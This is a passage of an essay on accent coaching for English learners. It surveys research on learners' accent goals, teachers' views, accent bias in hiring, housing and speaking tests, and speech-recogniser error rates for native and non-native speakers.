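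Other critics say the Core replaces one set of rules with another. Guo cites Rebecca Dauer, who raised this objection in 2005, and another linguist who considers any choice of core features somewhat arbitrary. Jenkins replies that students should have a choice, and that the Core gives them an alternative to native models and lets them keep a regional accent, as native speakers do. She also intended the list as a starting point for further testing. Haslam and Zetterholm, in *The role of consonant clusters in English as a lingua franca intelligibility*, point out that teachers of lingua franca English have few other research-based resources.

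This is a fair defence of the Core as teaching advice. It is less convincing once a developer turns the list into a score, because a learner who sees "here" in red will take it as a mistake, whatever Jenkins intended. A Londoner's "here" would also be marked red. The evidence for requiring the *r* in "here" is weak, and Fec cites researchers who argue that it is especially hard for Japanese and other Asian speakers. A coach could use the Core as a list of features to test with its own listeners, without enforcing all of it.

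The hardest practical objection is that few learners have just one audience. Fec's students in Japan usually practise with classmates who share their first language. Some then study abroad, where they meet native speakers and learners from many countries, and nobody can predict whom they will later speak English with at work. They also take listening tests recorded by native speakers. If a coach adds every feature that any possible listener might need, its target will move back toward a native standard.

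Listeners with different L1s largely agree about who is easy to understand, so their needs probably overlap a good deal. The contrast between *r* and *l* belongs on nearly any list of priorities for a Japanese learner, as does the vowel contrast in "leave" and "live", even if some listeners can't hear it. A coach can teach these shared features first and use information about the learner's audience to decide whether to teach disputed ones, such as *th* and word stress. Fec similarly recommends the Core for Japanese universities but adds practice on *th* because some of the students' listeners will need it.

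## The case for the learner's own choice, and what learners say they want

One reason to let learners choose their own target accent is that they usually have a better idea than an app developer of who they will speak English with. Their goals also differ, so any single target would suit some of them badly. An actor may need to pass for a Texan, someone taking a speaking exam wants marks, and someone who has married into a family in Cork may just want to tell a story at dinner without having to repeat it.

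The other reason is respect for learners, who live with their accents all day and so have a strong claim to decide whether to change them. Dao (2018), in *Learners' Perspectives on English Pronunciation Teaching and Learning*, cites Jane Setter for the view that this choice belongs to individual learners, not to teachers, schools or governments. Hartshorn (2013), in *An Analysis of ESL Learner Preferences for Native Accent Retention and Reduction*, imagines an ideal programme in which learners who want to keep their accent would work on being understood, and those who want to sound native would go as far as their ability and motivation allowed. An app could do this by tailoring its corrections to each user.

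A developer who accepts this position still has to find out what learners want, and their answers depend heavily on the question.

### Would you like to sound like a native speaker?

Most learners say they want to sound like native speakers. In the best-known survey, from 2002, the applied linguist Ivor Timmis asked learners to choose between two imaginary students, one who could pass for a native speaker and one with a foreign accent that people everywhere understood. Guo summarises two Chinese surveys with more direct questions, by He and Li (2009) and Fang (2016). Dawson (2013) surveyed adult immigrants at a college in western Canada. Dao asked Vietnamese students about this twice, in the 2018 interviews and again for *The Effects of the Teacher on L2 Pronunciation Learning* (2022).

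| Researchers | Learners | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timmis | About 400, in 14 countries | Which of the two students would you rather be? | About two-thirds chose the one who could pass for native |
| He and Li | 820 students and 210 teachers, China | Do you want to sound like a native speaker? | 82% yes |
| Fang | Students at a university English centre, China | Do you want to sound like a native speaker? | 79% yes |
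| Dawson | 42 immigrants, Canada | Would you like to sound like a native speaker, if possible? | 81% yes |
| Dao, interviews | 38 students, Vietnam | Would you like people to mistake you for a native speaker? | 31 of 38 yes |
| Dao, survey | 157 first-year English majors, Vietnam | Is a native-like accent your goal? | 76% yes |

The similar figures from China, Vietnam and Canada suggest that the wish is common and sincere. But saying yes takes no effort, and none of these questions included how long the work would take or how likely it is to succeed. Hartshorn cites estimates that between one adult in 1,000 and one in 100 can acquire native-like speech. Even at the higher rate, the expected number of successes among the 31 Vietnamese students who said yes is about 0.3.

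Asking learners how they would spend fifty hours of practice would reveal more than asking whether they want a native accent. Someone who would love to pass for an American might still spend all fifty on vocabulary, or on the few sounds that make colleagues ask them to repeat themselves. Subtirelu (2013), in *What (do) learners want (?)*, draws two distinctions that a yes-or-no question would miss: whether native norms are a theoretical ambition or an actual goal, and whether learners want to follow them entirely or partially.

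The Chinese surveys also show that people can respect a local variety without wanting to speak it. About 80% of He and Li's respondents believed that non-native speakers can speak standard English, and 57% agreed that a variety developed in China could best express Chinese culture, yet 82% wanted to sound native. In a 2004 survey of 1,261 students that Guo also reports, 79% preferred American English, 30% British English and only 2% the Chinese variety. Students could apparently give more than one answer. Fewer than one in ten had heard of World Englishes, so most were rejecting an option they knew little about.

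Learners who know what they want may still not know which pronunciation problems make them hard to understand. For *What Do ESL Students Say About Their Accents?* (2003), Derwing interviewed 100 adult immigrants with intermediate English. Over half felt that pronunciation contributed to their communication problems, but many couldn't name a single difficulty. Those who could tended to name a few noticeable sounds that generally have little effect on intelligibility. Such a learner might ask for help with saying "tink" for "think" and never mention trouble with "live". A coach can therefore respect learners' goals without relying on them to diagnose their own errors.

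### Would you rather keep your accent?

Hartshorn asked how many learners want to keep the accent of their first language. The 345 participants came from 37 countries and had just enrolled in an intensive English programme in the United States. They rated 11 statements, such as "My native accent is an important part of my personal identity", from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 8 (very strongly agree).

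The average was 3.23, between "disagree" and "somewhat disagree". Hartshorn counted 278 students (81%) as preferring to reduce their accent and 67 (19%) as preferring to keep it. Only 31 students (9%) more than somewhat agreed that they wanted to keep it, including one who agreed very strongly.

The 81% probably includes people who don't care much either way. Hartshorn treated disagreement with the statements as a preference for accent reduction, but several of them concern national pride or love of country. A Korean student who sees no link between accent and patriotism would have scored closer to the "reduction" side without wanting to change their accent. However, the students disagreed most with the statement that they didn't want teachers to make their English sound just like a native speaker's, which is direct evidence that most of them welcomed the attempt.

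Hartshorn then compared the 31 students who clearly wanted to keep their accent with the 58 who most strongly wanted to reduce it. Students with weaker English, and those whose first language was further from English, were more likely to want to keep their accent. Hartshorn suggests that for some people the wish may fade as their English improves. Or weaker students may have misread some of the statements, since the survey was in English, although teachers helped where needed. Students who expected to live in an English-speaking country in ten years were also more likely to want to keep their accent, which is surprising if people mainly change their accents to fit in.

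Respondents agreed most with the statement that how much of an accent a student uses depends on the listener. In one of Hartshorn's follow-up interviews, a student who wanted to keep an accent said they pronounced words more carefully with important people. A coach should not ask such a learner to pick one accent for all occasions.

### Two answers from the same pupils

A master's thesis shows how much wording can matter within one small group. For *[wɔtər] or [wɔːtə]?* (the American and British pronunciations of "water"), Oberlechner (2026) surveyed 30 pupils at a secondary school in Vienna. They first rated general statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). On average, they gave 3.63 to the statement that the most important goal of pronunciation is to be easily understood, and 2.73 to the statement that a native-sounding accent is the ideal goal for learners.

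Oberlechner also asked the pupils to choose their own main goal. Seventeen (57%) chose to sound like a native speaker, 14 of American English and three of British English. Eleven (37%) chose to be understood, and two didn't know. A researcher who had only the ratings would conclude the opposite, that these pupils put intelligibility first.

The answers needn't conflict, because the statements were about learners in general and the choice was about the pupils themselves. Many of the pupils may have felt that people already understood them, and picked a native accent as the next thing to work on. If so, a developer shouldn't treat their choice as a rejection of intelligibility. The percentages come from 30 pupils in two classes at one school, so they are weak evidence about Austria as a whole, but the gap between the two answers shows the risk of relying on any single question.

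### Goals from an online course

Open questions let learners state their own goals rather than choose between goals someone else has written. In *Insights from English Pronunciation MOOC Users*, Henderson, Rupp and colleagues (2025) studied comments from a free online course, English Pronunciation in a Global World. A first-week exercise asked participants to "formulate concrete pronunciation goals for yourself". They posted 8,791 comments in reply over seven runs of the course, from 2019 to 2022. The researchers focused on the 2,169 from people in Central and South America.

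Two of the researchers coded 210 of these comments by hand, the first 30 from each run. Intelligibility was the most common theme, in 86 of them (41%). A comment usually received two to four labels and could count under both intelligibility and the wish to sound native, so 86 is not the number of people who preferred being understood to sounding native. One participant, for example, wanted everyone to understand them, "especially in my career", and also wanted to try to sound like a native speaker from the UK.

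The researchers then searched all 2,169 comments for particular words. "Understood" appeared 498 times and "understand" 496 times. Many people wanted both native and non-native speakers to understand them. Words for British English or England appeared 210 times, and words for American English or the US 167 times. The researchers were surprised that the American terms were less common, given the region's ties to the United States. Even if every one of these British and American mentions came from a different comment, more than four-fifths of the comments contained none of them, so most people apparently didn't name a national accent when they could state a goal in their own words.

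Work came up more often than travel. Henderson and colleagues count 193 references to employment and 25 to travel, but their employment total includes 47 words beginning with "stud", such as "study" and "student". Excluding these leaves just under 150, which is still far more than for travel but at most about 7% of the comments. The individual goals are more informative than the totals. One person wanted to care for elderly people in England and knew that this required speaking "in an understandable way". Others included an actress, an accountant, an airline employee and someone who hoped to become a television reporter. Another hoped that better pronunciation would help "to avoid some discrimination problems".

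The course probably influenced the answers. It promotes intelligibility, and participants wrote their goals just after lessons on intelligibility, credibility and identity. Several of the published comments contain almost the same phrase, about developing "an English accent that is understood by other speakers of English". People writing independently would be unlikely to choose such similar wording, so they probably took it from the course. Some of the 498 uses of "understood" may therefore repeat the course's language. Also, at most about 7% of the nearly 128,000 people who took part in the seven runs posted a goal.

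The study is therefore weak evidence about how many learners in the region want to sound native, but much better evidence that learners have specific purposes that a choice between "native" and "intelligible" leaves out.

### What learners mean by "native" and "fluent"

A learner who asks for a native accent may want something else that they associate with it. Most of the Vietnamese students who told Dao they would like to pass for native speakers saw this as proof of achievement and hard work. In the later survey's follow-up interviews, three of eight students said a native accent would make them sound professional and feel more confident. Guo describes a 2014 study in which 15 of 18 participants wanted a native-like accent, which they associated with status, prestige and good English. Some also thought it would make them easier to understand.

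These reasons call for different coaching. A learner who wants colleagues to understand "I think they want to leave here" needs to stop pronouncing "leave" as "live" but can keep pronouncing "think" as "tink". A learner who wants proof of achievement might be just as happy with a high exam score. Both errors may matter for a learner who wants respect from native speakers, depending on how those speakers react to accents.

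"Fluent" is just as ambiguous. Words related to fluency appeared 482 times in the Latin American comments, about a quarter of them alongside words for understanding or intelligibility. Henderson and colleagues suspect that many participants treated fluency and intelligibility as the same thing, while others seemed to mean speed or confidence. If a coach interprets "fluent" as fewer pauses, a learner who wants to be easier to understand could spend weeks practicing the wrong skill.

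Some learners can't recognise the accent they say they want. In 2006, Scales and colleagues played recordings of different accents to 37 learners of English. More than half wanted to sound native, but only a little over a quarter correctly identified the American accent. The Viennese pupils did better, perhaps because they hear so much American English online. Most who named a celebrity whose accent they liked identified that accent correctly, although one thought Roger Federer's was American.

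Pupils found it harder to recognise their own accent. Oberlechner recorded them reading a short text and checked two features that distinguish American from British speech, the *r* in words like "river" and the *d*-like sound in the middle of "water". Of the 15 pupils who described their accent as more American or more British, 11 were right by this measure. The only one who chose British used the American version in 89% of the places tested. If this pupil selected "British" in an app to keep their present accent, the app would mark most of those sounds as wrong.

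### What teachers prefer

In English-speaking countries, teachers mostly reject the goal learners say they want. Rost (2024) surveyed 28 teachers of adult learners in Utah for *Examining Inner Circle Teacher Beliefs About Native-Like and Comprehensible Speech*. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 4.46 with statements favouring comprehensible speech and 2.67 with statements favouring a native-like accent. Rost acknowledges that the questions made the study's purpose fairly obvious, so some teachers may have given the answer they thought respectable.

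An earlier Canadian survey that Rost cites had a similar result. Only 12% of teachers agreed that a pronunciation programme should eliminate foreign accents as far as possible, and 83% disagreed. Among Dawson's immigrants, also in Canada, 81% would like to sound native. The gap between the two groups may be smaller than it looks, because teachers could refuse to make accent removal the aim of a whole programme and still be glad to help a student who asked for it.

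Teachers elsewhere often hold views closer to those of learners. In a 2005 survey in Greece, 78% of teachers thought it at least fairly important for their students to acquire a native-like accent. Two-thirds of the Vietnamese students in Dao's survey said their teachers had encouraged them to aim for one. Young, Walsh and Schartner, who ran focus groups and recorded classes in China, Thailand, India, Spain and Turkey, found that the native speaker is still the dominant model, but that alternatives based on World Englishes appeal to both teachers and learners.

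Teachers and learners who both want a native model may want different ones. In a European survey by Henderson, Frost and colleagues, teachers reported using RP (Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England), but recognised that some students might prefer General American. Teaching in Austria still leans toward British English, but among the Viennese pupils who wanted a native accent, American English was by far more popular than British.

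Teachers' views can also shift with the method used to study them. Uchida and Sugimoto (2020), in *Pronunciation Goals of Japanese English Teachers in the EFL Classroom*, report that most of the 100 Japanese schoolteachers in their earlier survey thought non-native teachers should strive for a native accent. The researchers then had 16 trainee teachers read and discuss two texts on intelligible pronunciation before writing an essay on what teachers should aim for. Only three argued for native-like pronunciation. Others thought intelligible speech was enough, and several were torn between the two. Some misunderstood the goal of intelligibility. They assumed that a Japanese accent would make them more intelligible because their Japanese pupils would find it familiar, and forgot about listeners from other countries.

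Some of the teachers in Utah wrote that the goal was up to the learner. They also knew this could mean helping someone adapt to prejudice. One teacher wrote that holding an accent against job applicants "is unfair and should not happen", but accepted that it may happen anyway.

### Preferences shaped by circumstances

Critics of native models see such prejudice as a reason to distrust the surveys. People who grow up with British and American textbooks, take exams that reward those accents, and hear others mock their own will probably say they want to sound native. Teachers add to the pressure, as in Vietnam. An app can add to it too, because if it offers only General American, every user will appear to have chosen that accent. On this view, a developer who gives learners what they ask for helps keep the prejudice going and may profit from it.

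The usual reply is that overriding the learner's wish is paternalistic. If a company removes the American option because it believes employers should accept all accents, employers don't change and the learner may miss out on a job. Guo, whose equity argument rests on similar incentives, also objects to the assumption that a Chinese learner's real identity must show in a Chinese accent. That assumption reduces a person's identity to how they pronounce English and treats anyone who wants something else as confused.

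Social pressure can also make people want to keep an accent. Hartshorn cites research in which learners risked seeming disloyal to their own group if they sounded too much like the other. In another study, an American woman living in Norway dismissed foreigners with very native-like Norwegian as "fake". If outside pressure disqualified a preference, it would often disqualify the wish to keep an accent too, and hardly anyone would have a preference worth respecting.

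So a developer needs to know how circumstances shaped a learner's wish, not just that they did. Some learners want a native accent because they believe that nobody will understand them without one. Evidence can correct this belief, and their goal may then change. Others correctly expect an examiner or employer to penalize them for a non-native accent. The penalty may be unjust, but deciding to avoid it isn't a mistake. Still others have never considered an alternative, like most of the Chinese students who hadn't heard of World Englishes. They need to hear about other options before their answer means much.

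Giving learners information does seem to change what they say they want, but it is hard to tell why. The Japanese trainees wrote their essays for a course that one of the researchers taught, after reading texts that supported intelligible pronunciation. The online learners stated their goals after similar lessons. Both groups may have reconsidered what they wanted, or they may have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted. A fairer test would be to give learners the strongest arguments for each target and ask them again some weeks later, preferably through someone with no stake in the answer.

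### From a wish to an informed choice

A learner who says "I want to sound American" is expressing a wish, and the reason might be an acting job, a colleague who keeps misunderstanding them, or a love of American films. To make an informed choice, the learner also needs to know roughly how much effort the accent would take and what else the same effort could achieve.

Suppose a learner has fifty hours to practice and says "I tink they want to live here" for "I think they want to leave here". The coach could offer to spend the time on the vowel of "leave" and other contrasts that often cause misunderstandings, or to divide it among every feature that sounds un-American. It should tell the learner that they would probably still have a noticeable accent after the second plan. An actor or someone who simply enjoys the work might still choose that plan. A learner whose real aim is to be understood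 by a colleague would probably choose the first, even if they had just ticked "native" on a survey.

None of the surveys described above offered learners a choice like this. Their results are good evidence of what learners admire, and a good reason to keep native accents available. But they do little to show that most learners would accept the effort of pursuing one, so they don't justify making a native accent the default.

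Better information won't settle every case. One participant in the online course wanted a British accent but planned to work in the United States. A coach could explain how Americans tend to react to different accents and how much practice each would take, but it couldn't determine how much the pleasure of sounding British matters to that person.

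## What an accent costs a speaker who is already understood

A learner may have good reason to want to sound American for job interviews. If employers mark candidates down for accents they easily understand, a coach that aims only at clear speech leaves the learner at a disadvantage. This is the best argument for teaching a native accent rather than intelligibility alone, and its strength depends on how large the disadvantage is and whether practice can reduce it.

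### Ratings of job candidates

In the usual experiment, people hear equally qualified candidates with different accents and say whom they would hire. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 27 such studies from six countries, with 4,576 participants. Candidates with a standard accent scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than those without one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a candidate with a standard accent would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of one with a non-standard accent about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

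*A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same gap, 0.46, though the two reviews probably share many experiments.

The candidates' comprehensibility did not significantly change the size of the bias in either review, but how competent they seemed did predict it. This is good evidence that clear speech alone doesn't remove the penalty, and it weakens a defense recruiters might give for such ratings, that staff have to be understood. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers tend to choose speakers who are fairly easy to follow, and comprehensibility can't explain much of the bias if it hardly varies.

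The penalty also depends on the speaker's gender. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Spence reports that accent affected ratings of women but not men. Maindidze and colleagues found bias against both, but more against women. ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* reports that when 153 Australians rated the employability of 30 voices, they rated Anglo women highest, ahead of Anglo men, and women with non-Anglo accents lowest.

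The effect of an accent also depends on the speaker's race. *The Influence of Accent and Race on Evaluation of Job Candidates* (2024) reports a study in which 375 white Americans judged white, Black and Asian candidates with standard or foreign accents. Candidates with foreign accents seemed less American and were less likely to get the job, but this pattern was weaker or absent for the Asian candidate. Some listeners may see an Asian candidate as foreign regardless of accent. If so, losing a foreign accent would help that candidate less.

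Spence also reports strong prejudice against foreign accents but none between regional ones, such as American and British. If that is right, a nurse who wanted to avoid the penalty in Cork would have no reason to prefer an American accent to an Irish one. But Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) describes a third review, of 22 studies, which concluded that regional dialects can also count against applicants.

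### An experiment with money at stake

People who rate an imaginary candidate lose nothing if they judge badly. *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave 1,472 people in the United States a financial reason to judge well. Acting as employers, they assessed 72 real workers, who had taken a maths test and a verbal test of 15 questions each and had recorded a short paragraph about their taste in drinks, desserts and colours. The employers predicted each worker's score and named the most they would pay to hire that worker. They earned more if their prediction was accurate, or if they hired someone who had done well and paid less than the work was worth.

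Half of the workers counted as accented because ELSA, the English-speaking app, gave them less than 90% for pronunciation or intonation. Some employers heard recordings that kept the workers' pronunciation but replaced their voices with a standard synthetic one. The others heard the same words in a synthetic American accent. When the accent was hidden, employers rated the two groups of workers almost equally. When they could hear it, a gap opened:

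| Accented workers compared with the others | Maths test | Verbal test |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in predicted score when employers heard the accent | 0.33 points | 0.66 points |
| Actual difference in average score | 0.92 points lower | 0.81 points lower |
| Drop in pay offered | 3.0 cents (3.5%) | 7.2 cents (7.9%) |
| Drop in pay, allowing for length of recording | 1.4 cents (not significant) | 3.9 cents |
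| Drop in pay when employers saw a partial test score | None detected | 10.2 cents (16%) |

The maths questions needed hardly any English, and every worker read from the same script, so the employers weren't reacting to grammar or vocabulary. The employers also had to answer questions about what they had heard, so they must have understood a good part of it, although Taveras and colleagues didn't measure intelligibility.

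The gap between employers' predictions for accented workers and native speakers didn't shrink when Taveras and colleagues accounted for each worker's real score. They conclude that the employers held inaccurate beliefs, but this doesn't follow. An employer who knew only each group's average score would predict the same lower score for every accented worker, however well that worker did, so the gap wouldn't shrink then either. In this pool the accented workers did score lower on average, by more than the employers predicted, though with 72 workers the difference could easily be chance. The predictions are still unfair to individuals, because an accented worker who does as well as a native speaker gets a lower offer.

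Taveras and colleagues should give more attention to the length of the recordings. Longer recordings drew lower offers, and controlling for length cut the verbal penalty nearly in half. Part of the apparent penalty for an accent may therefore be a penalty for slow or halting speech, which a coach that aims at comprehensibility would work on anyway. The two are hard to separate because people with strong accents often speak more slowly.

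### Jobs and flats outside the laboratory

Dollmann, Kogan and Weißmann (*When your accent betrays you*, 2024) followed young people from immigrant families in Germany. Trained raters scored the strength of their accents on a nine-point scale, using recordings of them reading aloud at about age 20. The researchers then checked what they were doing at 23 to 26.

After allowing for family background, education, vocabulary and reasoning ability, each step up the accent scale was associated with a drop of 3.5 percentage points in the share of people working or training in occupations where language is important. Among the 699 who were already in work, accent was not significantly linked to income or occupational status. The income estimate was imprecise, though, and is compatible with anything from about 7% less to 4% more income for each step on the scale.

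Dollmann and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that an accent makes some jobs harder to do, and they find no sign that employers discriminate. Their evidence against discrimination is thin. They reasoned that employers who often meet accented speakers should hold fewer false beliefs about them, so accent should matter less in places and occupations with many immigrants. They found that it mattered no less there. But an employer who simply dislikes an accent, or expects customers to dislike it, might not change with experience. Their classification of jobs is also odd in places, since it counts medical assistants among the workers for whom language is not important, even though patients may need to understand them.

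A telephone experiment gives cleaner evidence of discrimination, though in housing. In *Ethnic Discrimination in the German Housing Market* (Horr, Hunkler and Kroneberg, 2018), callers asked about flats to let. A Turkish name alone made no significant difference. Callers with a Turkish name and an accent got significantly fewer invitations to view, but mentioning a steady job made up for the disadvantage. Many of those letting the flats seem to have taken the accent as a clue to the caller's finances, and dropped the inference when they had better information.

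### Do people believe accented speakers less?

A nurse needs patients to believe instructions as well as understand them. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) asked 30 native speakers of American English to judge the truth of trivia such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can". Native speakers and speakers with mild or heavy foreign accents read the statements aloud, and the listeners marked each one on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

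The researchers tried to rule out prejudice about what foreigners know. They explained that the speakers were only reading what the experimenter had written, and had the listeners record a few statements themselves to demonstrate this. In a second experiment, they warned 27 new listeners that hard-to-understand speech might seem less believable.

| Average truth rating (cm) | Native | Mild accent | Heavy accent |
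|---|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 7.59 | 6.95 | 6.84 |
| With a warning | 7.47 | 7.52 | 6.90 |

Lev-Ari and Keysar's explanation is that listeners mistake the effort of understanding a statement for doubt about it. If so, their results support teaching for comprehensibility more than teaching a native accent. The judges who sorted the speakers into "mild" and "heavy" accents rated how hard each speaker was to understand, not how foreign the speaker sounded.

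The effect may not be real, however. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, tried to reproduce it with 65 students in Texas and found no difference in truth ratings between native speakers and speakers with Brazilian Portuguese or Korean accents. Their accented speakers might have been so easy to understand that listeners had no difficulty to mistake for doubt. So they had 60 other students estimate product prices after hearing reviews from native speakers and from non-native speakers whom a separate group had found harder to understand. Good reviews raised the estimates and bad ones lowered them, equally for both kinds of reviewer. Adding background noise to a native speaker's trivia statements didn't make them less believable either.

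Price estimates and truth ratings are different measures, and neither team used many speakers. But the failed replication had more than twice as many listeners as the original. The evidence for a credibility penalty is much weaker than the evidence for a hiring penalty, and a company shouldn't cite the credibility penalty to sell accent training.

### Speaking tests as gatekeepers

Universities and immigration departments use speaking tests to decide whom to admit, so a test that penalised accent could keep a clear speaker from getting a degree place or a visa. The published criteria mostly describe clarity. Kang and Hirschi quote the top level of the TOEFL speaking scale, which allows minor difficulties with pronunciation or intonation that "do not affect overall intelligibility". The top band of IELTS requires speech that is "effortless to understand", but it also requires "a full range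 of pronunciation features with precision and subtlety", which an examiner could easily read as describing a native speaker.

Kang and Hirschi complain that the wording of pronunciation criteria in tests such as TOEFL and IELTS is too vague to apply consistently. TOEFL doesn't define "overall intelligibility". IELTS defines Band 7 as all the strengths of Band 6 and some of those of Band 8, so examiners have no features specific to Band 7 to listen for. Kang and Hirschi also describe an analysis of 120 recordings from Cambridge exams in which stress, pitch and fluency contributed much more to proficiency levels than errors in individual sounds did. A candidate with fifty hours to practise for such an exam might gain more from working on stress and pausing than from perfecting an American *r*.

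When software does the scoring, the written criteria matter less than what the developers trained it to reward. A company such as Duolingo, which says that it scores intelligibility, could check whether it does by comparing the scores of candidates who have different first languages but whom listeners transcribe equally well. Comparing average scores by first language isn't enough, because the groups may differ in how well they speak English.

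The best-known complaint about an automated speaking test came from a native speaker. In 2017 newspapers reported that Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet with two university degrees, had scored too low on the speaking section of PTE Academic, a computer-scored test she took to apply for permanent residency in Australia. Pearson, which runs the test, denied that anything was wrong with it or its scoring software, and pointed out that the immigration department set a high bar for applicants.

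One person's result can't show that Kennedy's accent lowered her score, although the press coverage emphasized it. Hesitation, a poor recording or an unfamiliar task could also have lowered the score. Pearson's reply doesn't settle the matter either. If the required score was so high that an educated native speaker could miss it, either the test measured something besides the ability to speak English, or the department was demanding more than most jobs need. An accent coach might conceivably have helped Kennedy pass, but it wouldn't have made her any easier for Australian pet owners to understand.

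### Who should pay?

Speakers pay for accent training and give up their evenings to do it. That burden seems misplaced if the listener is at fault. An accent course helps only the applicant who takes it, but a recruiter can help every later applicant by changing how the company runs its interviews.

Experience doesn't seem to make recruiters less biased. Freie Universität Berlin reports no evidence that human-resources professionals were less biased than other people, and the disadvantage was no smaller when the interviewers spoke a non-standard variety themselves. The researchers recommend structured interviews, with questions set in advance and answers marked on their content. ANU suggests hiding accents altogether, which would be awkward when hiring a receptionist, though it could work for an accountant.

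Giving employers better information has had mixed results. In the experiment by Taveras and colleagues, some employers saw a worker's results on five of the fifteen questions. For these employers, the pay gap disappeared for maths but not for verbal skills, as if they trusted the accent more than the test. Employers may need very direct evidence before they stop treating an accent as a sign of poor English.

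Companies can also train people to understand unfamiliar accents. Listeners adapt quickly, so this should make conversations easier. It may do little to reduce bias in hiring, because the bias in the two large reviews hardly depended on how easy the candidates were to understand. A warning like the one Lev-Ari and Keysar gave would cost even less than training, but theirs helped only the speakers with mild accents.

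In the United States, employers may not discriminate by national origin, and rejecting someone for their accent can break that rule. But employers may turn down someone whose accent materially interferes with the work. In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court sided with a city that had refused a clerk's job to a Filipino applicant after interviewers reported that he was hard to understand. He had the top score on the written exam. Having members of the public transcribe his speech would have provided better evidence than the interviewers' impressions.

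Small penalties are also hard to prove. Nobody could detect a 7% difference in a single pay offer, and an applicant who never hears back usually doesn't know why. OnLabor's *The Sound of Discrimination* adds that accent can affect how employers treat and pay people after hiring them.

Call centres can also use software, sold by companies such as Sanas, that changes a worker's accent during a call. A customer in Texas hears a more American accent, and the worker doesn't have to practise. Taveras and colleagues similarly used an American voice to hide accents, which removed nearly all of the gap, so good live conversion might do the same for a customer's first impression. But their software read out a transcript, which avoids the errors and delays of converting live speech.

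Accent conversion software does little to reduce prejudice, since customers never learn that their successful call was with someone in Manila, and the worker meets the same reaction in the next face-to-face interview. It also matters whether the worker chooses to use the software to avoid abuse or a manager requires it. Still, where the software works well and the worker wants it, there is less reason to spend months on accent training just to handle phone calls.

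### From a penalty to a reason for training

Listeners penalise accents, but this is a reason for coaches to remove them only if training can change an accent enough for employers to treat the speaker better. Adults rarely lose a foreign accent completely, so the case for removal depends on whether a partial reduction is enough.

If training removed a fifth of the distance between a learner's accent and the standard one, and the hiring penalty shrank in proportion, the penalty would fall from 0.47 standard deviations to about 0.38. The standard-accented candidate would then get the better rating about 60.5% of the time instead of 63%. That is a small gain for fifty hours of training, though it could matter over dozens of applications.

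The penalty may not shrink in proportion to the accent. A recruiter might sort voices into "foreign" and "not foreign", in which case a learner would gain nothing until the accent had almost gone. This possibility fits Maindidze and colleagues' finding that accent strength made no significant difference to the bias. It also fits Lev-Ari and Keysar's first experiment, in which a mild accent reduced credibility nearly as much as a heavy one. In their second experiment, only the heavy accent reduced credibility. If that result holds up, reducing a heavy accent helps mainly when listeners are also trying to be fair.

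Other evidence suggests that partial improvement could help. When Taveras and colleagues replaced their two categories with a continuous measure based on the ELSA scores, workers with lower scores got lower predictions on both tests and lower offers for verbal skills. In Germany, people with stronger accents were less likely to hold language-heavy jobs. But both studies compare different people. Those with milder accents may have arrived younger or differ in other ways that no app can change, so the results don't show how practice would affect one person.

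None of these researchers trained anyone's accent and then measured the penalty again, but the method Taveras and colleagues used would suit such a trial well. Researchers could record learners reading the same paragraph before and after fifty hours of practice, give all the recordings the same synthetic voice, and have employers make offers without knowing which recording is which. Some learners would work on a native accent, others on stress, pausing and the sounds that cause misunderstandings, and the rest would get no pronunciation training. If the first group's offers rose more than the second's, a learner worried about prejudice would have a good reason to choose the native accent. If they rose equally, the learner could keep their accent and still get whatever benefit training offers.

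## How well speech recognisers handle accented and non-native speech

Speech recognisers can transcribe accented speech badly even when the speaker grew up speaking English. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on American speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the average word error rates from that test as 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Scott and colleagues found a smaller gap, 20% against 15%, when they ran four commercial systems in 2022 on word lists from the Pacific Northwest, but they had only four speakers in each ethnic group.

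The best speech recognisers of 2005 had error rates of 20% to 30%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026). The leaders on a public ranking now average about 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. But averages can hide large differences between speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) orders recognisers by release date and describes lasting gaps between mainstream US English and minority varieties.

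### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten recognisers on more than 300 varieties of English. They concluded that as recognisers get better for native speakers, the gap between native and non-native speakers widens. Whether it widens depends on how one measures it.

The fairest comparison in their data comes from the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph. These are the results for five sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, with the gaps calculated from the published error rates:

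| Version of Whisper | Native speakers | L2 speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 231% |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 276% |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 331% |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 360% |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 367% |

The absolute gap is the L2 error rate minus the native one. The relative gap divides that difference by the native rate:

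relative gap = (L2 error rate − native error rate) ÷ native error rate

The relative gap is (11.9 − 3.6) ÷ 3.6, or about 231%, for the tiny version and (4.2 − 0.9) ÷ 0.9, or about 367%, for the large one. The relative gap grows with each increase in model size, even though the absolute gap shrinks.

The error rate for people who speak as they do matters most to a learner choosing a coach. Moving from the tiny version to the large one removes about eight errors per hundred words for L2 speakers and fewer than three for native speakers. The relative gap grows only because its denominator, the native error rate, falls close to zero. The relative gap is still useful for judging how evenly a developer's improvements are spread between the two groups, or for a speaking test in which L2 and native speakers compete.

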